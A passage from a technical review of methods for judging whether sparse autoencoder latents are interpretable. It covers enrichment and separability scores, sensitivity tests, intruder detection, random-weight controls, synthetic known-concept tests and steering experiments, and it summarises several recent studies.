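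The most dominant quartile of latents scored lower than the others in 65% of the SAEs, and the average gap was 2.3 percentage points. The gap was wider for TopK SAEs, at 5.1 points, but two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. Firing rates don't seem to explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers compared dominant latents with others that fired about equally often.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. The dominant quartile scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three sizes of the Qwen3 model, no more than expected by chance. The size of the gap also depends on which language models are used as explainer and judge. In a check on six SAEs, it ranged from 3 to 19 points across different combinations.

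#### A test with known concepts

The paper's test on synthetic data needs no explanations or judge. The researchers trained 210 SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts and scored each latent with

$$\frac{r_c - p_c}{1-p_c}$$

where $r_c$ is how often concept $c$ is present when the latent fires, and $p_c$ is how often it is present overall. This has the same form as the corrected enrichment score, but it counts every activation above zero instead of the top $k$.

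For each latent, the researchers chose the concept with the highest score on 25,000 examples, then recomputed its score on 25,000 held-out examples. Dominant latents scored lower on average at all six SAE sizes, and the overall difference would be very unlikely by chance alone ($p \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-12}$).

The difference was small, however. In SAEs with 768 latents, the dominant quartile averaged 0.082 and the rest 0.106, both very low scores. For a concept with a base rate of 5%, a score of 0.1 means that the concept is present in only 14.5% of the examples on which the latent fires. Latents in both groups were therefore heavily mixed across all their activations, although their top sets could have looked much purer.

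#### When the most important latents are unstable

A separate problem is that the latents ranked most important may not reappear when the SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models with a few extremely large activations in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. These activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Each newly trained SAE reconstructed this direction from a different set of latents, and those latents dominated the importance rankings. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

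Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction largely solved the problem. The share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Delisle and Tan did not rank latents by DAME's definition of dominance, but a latent that reconstructs much of a very large direction would probably rank high by that measure too. A researcher should check that the most dominant latents in such a model reappear in a second run before interpreting them.

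### Comparing whole activation distributions

If inputs already have concept labels, a researcher can compare all of a latent's activations on one concept with all of those on another. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this with a separability score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how different probability distributions are. Suppose there are $C$ concepts, $f_i$ is the distribution of the latent's activations on concept $i$, and $M$ is the average of these distributions. The score is

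$$J = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 C}}$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if the latent behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap.

A simple case has two concepts, sport and business, and a latent that is either on or off. If the latent is on for 90% of sport articles and 10% of business articles, the average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and each concept's distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The score is the square root of the difference, $\sqrt{0.531}$, or 0.73. If the latent is on for 60% of sport articles and 40% of business articles, the score falls to 0.17.

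Fereidouni and colleagues compared the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B with the latents of two SAEs on five labelled datasets. On news articles with four topics, the average score was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The scores rose in the same order on all five datasets, but by much less for texts labelled by emotion (0.32, 0.43 and 0.45).

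Part of this improvement may come from how the score treats rare latents. The score is 1 whenever all of a latent's activations belong to one concept, so a latent that fires on a single article gets a perfect score. Larger SAEs often have more latents that rarely fire, which would raise their average score. The score also depends on how finely the labels divide the inputs, as class purity does.

A high score can also come from a latent that responds to two labelled concepts at different strengths. Suppose a latent activates at about 2 on every sport article and about 5 on every business article. The distributions don't overlap, so the score is 1, yet the latent's top 50 would contain only business articles. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a latent may still count as monosemantic, because its activation level shows which concept is present.

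That argument is reasonable for someone who can treat different activation levels differently. The researchers tested a method that weakens an activation according to how typical its value is of the concept they want to remove. The method was more precise with SAE latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole latents or neurons to zero, the latents did better in only 19 of 40. Switching off the latent in the example would affect sport as well as business, even though its separability is perfect.

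### Inputs that should activate the latent but don't

A latent can also fail to fire on inputs that fit its label. When Ronge and colleagues tested coffee-related terms, a latent labelled "words related to coffee" fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica".

Enrichment ratios don't reveal such gaps, since the earlier latent that fired on only 12 of 500 court opinions still reached the maximum ratio.

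Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often a latent fires on new texts that resemble its known examples. For each latent, they collect 15 short passages, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. A language model reads these passages and writes ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. The method doesn't use a written explanation of the latent, so a bad explanation can't lower the score.

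The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. They kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still fired on at least 90% of them after the passages were shortened. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

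Ten passages give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 times, so the 23 are much stronger evidence.

Poor imitations by the language model could also explain the failures. To check this, people compared new passages with a latent's real examples without knowing where the new passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Poor imitations therefore can't explain most of the failures, at least for the highly interpretable latents in this check.

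Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. One possible reason is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. If an SAE has latents for both mathematics and algebra, it can use one fewer active latent by leaving the mathematics latent off whenever the algebra latent is on. The mathematics latent would then have a pure top set but miss algebra. The filters removed 51% of the latents at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million, which makes the SAE sizes somewhat harder to compare.

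### Latents that fire on much of the data

Top examples are least informative for dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs have a substantial number of latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. A latent that fires on 30% of ten million tokens has three million activations, and its top 50 are less than 0.002% of them.

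Counting all the activations doesn't help much either, because the maximum enrichment ratio falls as more inputs are counted. It is 10 for a latent that fires on 10% of tokens and 2 for one that fires on 50%. Counting documents instead of tokens lowers the maximum further, because a latent that fires on 10% of tokens will fire somewhere in almost every document.

Automatic labelling can give a specific label even to a latent that fires on almost every token. Ronge and colleagues found a latent labelled as references to climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. No concept can be more than about 1.03 times as common among those tokens as among all tokens, so the label cannot describe when the latent fires, though it might describe a few of its strongest activations.

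Dense latents seem to come from something in the language model's activations rather than from training errors, and Sun and colleagues have good evidence for this. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect.

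Many latents have functions that a list of passages would not reveal. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The strongest inputs for such a latent could cover any subject, so it would have low enrichment and high diversity, just as noise would. A scatter plot of activation against position would show this pattern. Other latents affect how certain the model is about the next word, and Sun and colleagues found these hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them.

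Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One such pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether the meanings depended on the text, the researchers strengthened each latent separately and had a language model judge which latent's examples the resulting continuation resembled. The judgments were undecided 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

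Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents represent a general property that nobody has recognised. But if the latents' meaning changes from text to text, collecting the strongest examples from many texts will make a latent seem to respond to several concepts even if it has one consistent function, such as keeping track of the current topic.

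## Testing a proposed meaning by other means

A label such as "case citations" sounds like one claim about a latent, but it can express three, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | For a latent labelled "case citations" | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared property | Most of the latent's top inputs contain a citation | Enrichment, diversity, reading the examples |
| Detection | The latent fires on citations in new texts and stays silent on similar texts without one | New inputs, chosen without looking at activations |
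| Use | The model relies on the latent when it processes or writes citations | Changing the latent and measuring the output |

Enrichment and diversity start from the inputs that activate the latent most, so they directly address only the property those inputs share. To test whether the latent detects that property, a researcher has to start from the property. For citations, the researcher would collect texts that contain them and texts with phrases that only resemble them, such as "347 U.S. soldiers", and then check the latent's activations on both. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test covers new texts that should activate a latent, and DAME checks whether an explanation predicts the order of activations, but neither uses near misses of this kind.

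Measures based on activations cannot show that the model uses a latent, because a latent's activation depends only on the model's layers up to the one where the SAE is attached. Randomizing the weights of all later layers would leave every enrichment ratio and diversity score unchanged, even though the model could no longer do anything sensible with the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) requires causal claims to be tested by changing the latent and measuring the effect.

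*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a latent's description. Selected activating examples alone are weak support. Support is moderate if the description predicts whether the latent activates on unseen examples with and without the described property, and stronger if the description also holds up against counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

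### Intruder detection

Intruder detection tests whether a latent's inputs visibly belong together, without anyone having to write a description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, use it because a latent can score badly on the usual tests just because its explanation was poor. Each trial has four steps:

1. Choose one decile of the latent's activations and sample four passages of 32 tokens from it.
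2. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one.
3. Highlight the activating tokens in the four genuine passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Ask a person or a language model to pick the intruder.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2, and were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The human scores for individual latents are rough because most come from 10 to 20 trials. In a ten-trial test, a latent with no pattern would score 50% or more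 by chance about 3% of the time.

A latent can respond to more than one concept and still get a high score. Suppose half of a latent's activating passages contain citations, the other half contain doses, and the intruder contains neither. In one trial out of eight, the four genuine passages all show the same concept, and the intruder is obvious. In three trials out of eight, two passages show each concept, and the intruder is still the only one that doesn't match another. In the remaining half of the trials, three passages show one concept and one shows the other, so two passages look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. A perfect judge would score 75% on this latent, which is higher than the average human score on real latents. If only a tenth of the passages contained doses and the rest contained citations, the score would be 85%.

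In a variation of the task, all five passages activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different activation decile. If most latents were either on or off for a single concept, judges could only guess, and would be right about 20% of the time. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a passage from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, though this could mean either that they involve other concepts or that the latent tracks the intensity of one concept. In the reverse case, with one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy was only about 13%, possibly because judges are least likely to suspect the clearest example of a concept.

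Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the judge with an embedding model. For each new passage, they compared its average similarity to activating passages with its average similarity to non-activating ones. This is close to the diversity score $D$ with a comparison group added. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human intruder scores, about the same as a language model's 0.75, but only after the researchers fine-tuned the embedding model on similar tasks. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.42, probably because an ordinary encoder isn't trained to focus on the highlighted words.

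### Intruders among proteins

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied intruder detection to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. In each trial, they showed a language model four windows of 33 residues on which a latent fired and one intruder window. They tested 141 latents, with 24 to 54 trials for each.

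The number of interpretable latents depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 141 latents, 17 (12%) reached an accuracy of 50%, which suggests a reasonably clear pattern, while 61 (43%) did better than chance in a significance test at the 5% level. About seven would pass that test by chance, so most of the 61 have some recognisable pattern. But a latent with 42 trials, the median number, can pass with 14 correct answers, which means the judge was wrong two-thirds of the time.

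Even for the 17 clear latents, the genuine windows may have only something simple in common. Jedryszek and Crook compared the judge with a rule that picks the window whose highlighted amino acids differ most from the others. The rule was right in 36.3% of all trials and the judge in 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 latents also passed with the rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to match that of the genuine windows, the judge was right only 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The prompt may have encouraged the judge to rely on amino-acid identity, because it included an instruction to consider that before anything more complex. The test would be better if intruders matched the genuine windows on the obvious property, just as matching patients by scanner improves the test for enrichment.

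The study also shows why a test needs its own controls. Twenty latents known to respond to single amino acids initially scored 17%, as if they had no pattern, because the judge's answer was limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same latents scored 97%. Scores can also be too high. If the researchers had highlighted random positions in the intruder, a program given only the positions could have found it 80% of the time, because genuine windows always have a highlighted residue in the centre. They avoided this by copying the highlighting pattern from another of the latent's own windows. Paulo and Belrose highlight random tokens in their intruders, so a similar check would be useful there.

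#### Checking the descriptions

Jedryszek and Crook then turned a written description of each of the 17 latents into predictions and tested them against protein databases. The amino acid named in each description was always right, and the structural or functional setting held up for 11 of the 16 latents where they could test it.

These tests calculate enrichment against a carefully chosen base rate. One latent seemed to respond to the histidine in His-Arg-Asp, a motif that is important in kinase enzymes. This motif was 114 times as common among the histidines on which the latent fired as among all histidines. Compared with all residues, the ratio would have been 4,516, mostly because any latent for histidines would look enriched for a motif that contains one. The latent fired on 9 of the 23 motifs in the data, so it is far more specific than sensitive.

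A description can be right even if its latent fails the intruder test. One latent scored 42%, below the threshold, but the histidines and cysteines it fired on were about six times as likely to be annotated as zinc-binding sites as histidines and cysteines overall. Jedryszek and Crook did not test whether Boltz-1 uses any of these latents.

### Random controls

Researchers can randomise the model or the SAE and score the resulting latents. If these score as well as trained latents, a good score is weak evidence of what the model or the SAE has learned.

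Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model explained each latent and used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The smallest randomised models did worse than their trained counterparts.

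A model with random weights still gives every word its own fixed vector, so each occurrence of a word produces a similar pattern in the activations. An SAE can learn a latent for the word from that pattern. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance.

A measure of diversity did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across distinct tokens, which is the quantity used to compute the effective number $N_1$. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers as latents responded to more varied wording. It stayed low in the randomised models, where latents fired on only one or a few tokens. Very low diversity in a text latent's activating tokens can therefore be a sign that the latent could have arisen without training the language model.

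#### Medical images

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, made a similar comparison with 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Their monosemanticity score is different from the MonoSemanticity score based on embeddings. It takes a latent's top ten images and multiplies two numbers:

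- the average overlap between the sets of organs visible in each pair of images, and
- one minus the entropy of the organ counts, divided by its maximum for the study's 121 organ labels.

Ten slices that all show only the liver would score 1, while ten that all show the same ten organs would score 0.52, so the score is biased towards latents for views with few organs.

For each model, Wesp and colleagues averaged the scores of the ten best latents in each of 32 SAE configurations. The averages ranged from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3, from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, and from 0.038 to 0.202 for the untrained model. They conclude that the untrained model falls well below both trained ones. This is clearly true for DINOv3, but the lower part of BiomedParse's range overlaps with the untrained model's. A score of 0.15 from one BiomedParse SAE would therefore not show whether the image model's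 training had contributed anything.

The similarity between neighbouring slices may have raised all of these scores. The data come from 1,844 scans with about 490 slices each, so a latent's top ten slices could be nearly identical and come from one person.

Classification separated the trained models from the untrained one more clearly. SAE codes from the untrained model had AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.651 for recognising anatomy, compared with about 0.82 for the best BiomedParse SAE and 0.85 for the best DINOv3 SAE. Reconstruction did not separate them, since the SAEs explained up to 91.5% of the variance in the untrained model's outputs and at most 84.1% in DINOv3's.

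#### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction in the reconstruction stays at its random starting value.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
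- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

The controls came close to ordinary SAEs on several standard tests. When a language model used descriptions of latents to predict which passages activate them, its predictions were right 87% of the time for the best control and 90% for the ordinary SAE. To test detection, the researchers picked the single latent that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. That latent classified 69% of texts correctly in the best control and 72% in the ordinary SAE, compared with 50% for guessing.

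Close is not the same as equal. In repeated runs across two language models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the detection test. The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction and $f$ is the direction of some concept at right angles to it, the latent can move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

without breaking the rule, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the concept, and its encoder is free to learn which inputs to respond to.

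The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for enrichment and diversity, because the encoder determines the top-$k$ set. It did much worse than an ordinary SAE, but about 30% of its latents still had prediction accuracies above 70%. If that share holds for the whole SAE, about 22,000 of its 73,728 latents look interpretable despite having random encoder weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found coherent top sentences for random directions in BERT.

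#### What a good score means when the control also scores well

A test is informative only if latents that reflect something the model learned in training pass it more often than latents from a random control do. Suppose half of an SAE's latents reflect something learned, and the other half behave like control latents. Suppose also that 90% of the first half pass the test. If 80% of control latents pass, a latent that passes has a 53% chance of reflecting something learned, barely more than the 50% chance it had before the test. If only 10% of control latents pass, the chance is 90%.

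The score can still be correct. A latent in a randomised model may respond to one word, and its top inputs do share that word, so someone who only wants to find documents containing the word can use the latent. The control undermines only the further conclusion that training created the latent or that the model depends on it.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also build data from known concepts and check whether the SAE recovers them. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) defined 75 kinds of shopping behaviour, or "modes", such as "Coffee Connoisseur" and "Rock Climber". They gave each of 100,000 imaginary shoppers between two and six modes and had a language model write a matching purchase history. They then used a transformer to turn each history into an embedding and tested whether an SAE with 300 latents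 could recover the modes.

It found 73 of the 75 modes, counting a mode as found if a latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's average embedding. The best of the classical methods compared on this measure found 59%.

Finding a mode's direction is easier than detecting which shoppers have it. In a related test on simpler embeddings, Kozaczuk and colleagues took the best latent for each mode and ranked all shoppers by its activation. They then checked what fraction of the top $n$ shoppers had the mode, where $n$ is the total number who have it. The average was 53%, compared with 39% for a method based on k-means clusters and 28% for single dimensions of the original embedding. An average mode applies to about 5% of the shoppers, so 53% is an enrichment ratio of roughly 10, but it also means that nearly half of the top shoppers did not have the mode.

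Splitting, in which several latents each respond to only some of the shoppers with a given mode, explains part of the gap between direction and detection. When the researchers merged latents with similar directions, the median correlation between a latent and its best-matching mode rose from about 0.35 to about 0.70.

Tests with known answers can also show where SAEs fail. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions active far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The shopping test was easier in at least one respect, because it had fewer modes (75) than dimensions (256).

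The number of dimensions also affects how well random controls perform. Kozaczuk and colleagues found that a soft-frozen SAE performed about as well as an ordinary one only when they compressed the embeddings to few dimensions. With 300 latents in 16 dimensions, some random directions will lie fairly close to any target, but this is much less likely in 128 dimensions. A control should therefore have the same number of latents and dimensions as the SAE under test.

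### Changing a latent and measuring the output

To find out whether a model uses a latent, a researcher can intervene, which means changing the latent's activation while the model is running and comparing the output with and without the change. If $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z$ the SAE's code for it and $z'$ the edited code, the safest way to apply the edit is

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

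If latent 3 has an activation of 2.0, setting it to zero subtracts 2.0 times column 3 of the decoder from $x$ and changes nothing else. Some studies instead replace $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the measured effect then reflects both the edit and this loss.

For the citation latent, a researcher could give the model the text "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S." and check whether switching the latent off makes "483" less likely. An equally large change in a random direction should have a smaller effect. Switching the latent off should also have little effect on the model's predictions for texts without citations.

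A successful edit still doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an edit carried information along a route the model does not ordinarily use. A small invented model shows how this can happen. Its activation consists of three numbers, $u$, $v$ and $w$, and it classifies a review as positive if $w + 2v$ is above zero. On ordinary reviews, $v$ is always 0, while $u$ and $w$ are both 1 if the review is positive and both −1 if it is negative. Therefore $w$ determines the classification, and $u$ has no effect.

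A researcher takes the direction (1, 1, 0), which separates positive from negative reviews because it includes $u$, and copies its value from a positive review into a negative one. This adds (1, 1, 0) to the negative review's activation of (−1, 0, −1), giving (0, 1, −1). The sum $w + 2v$ is now 1, so the model classifies the review as positive, but only because the edit switched on $v$, which is never active in ordinary use.

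The opposite error is possible too. If two latents carry the same information, switching off either one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. Switching off both together would reveal this.

Korznikov and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with random controls on edits such as copying latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After this edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72, while SAEs with fully frozen decoders scored about 0.55. Being able to make precise edits is therefore not good evidence that each latent corresponds to a distinct concept.

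A latent's selectivity also does not reliably predict how much it influences the model's behaviour. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that switching off the latents it studied changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but the most selective latents did not have the largest effects. Most made a small contribution to information that many latents shared.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

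Steering strengthens a latent to push a model's output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each latent from examples and predict which new passages would activate it. To measure steering, they added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it answered instructions. A judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

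More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the association was weak. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association. In about 65% of all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active latents per token, tau was −0.22, though that could be due to chance.

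Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output were obscuring a stronger association between interpretability and steering, so they selected latents that, when amplified, changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B. Some of this gain may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best. But the association with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

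A likely reason is that the two tests examine different parts of the SAE. Top inputs, enrichment ratios and diversity scores depend on the encoder, while the effect of steering depends on the decoder direction and how later layers process it. A latent could fire reliably on case citations but have a decoder direction that has little effect on later layers, or that makes the model write about courts in general.

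The weak association between interpretability and steering means that clear examples aren't enough to predict what changing a latent will do, so anyone who relies on such a change has to measure its effect. It doesn't prove that interpretable latents are unimportant. The study compares averages over 100 latents from each SAE, so it doesn't show how interpretability and steering are related among the latents of a single SAE. Steering can also push a latent to strengths and into contexts that never occur naturally, and a latent that steers badly may still affect how the model processes ordinary text.
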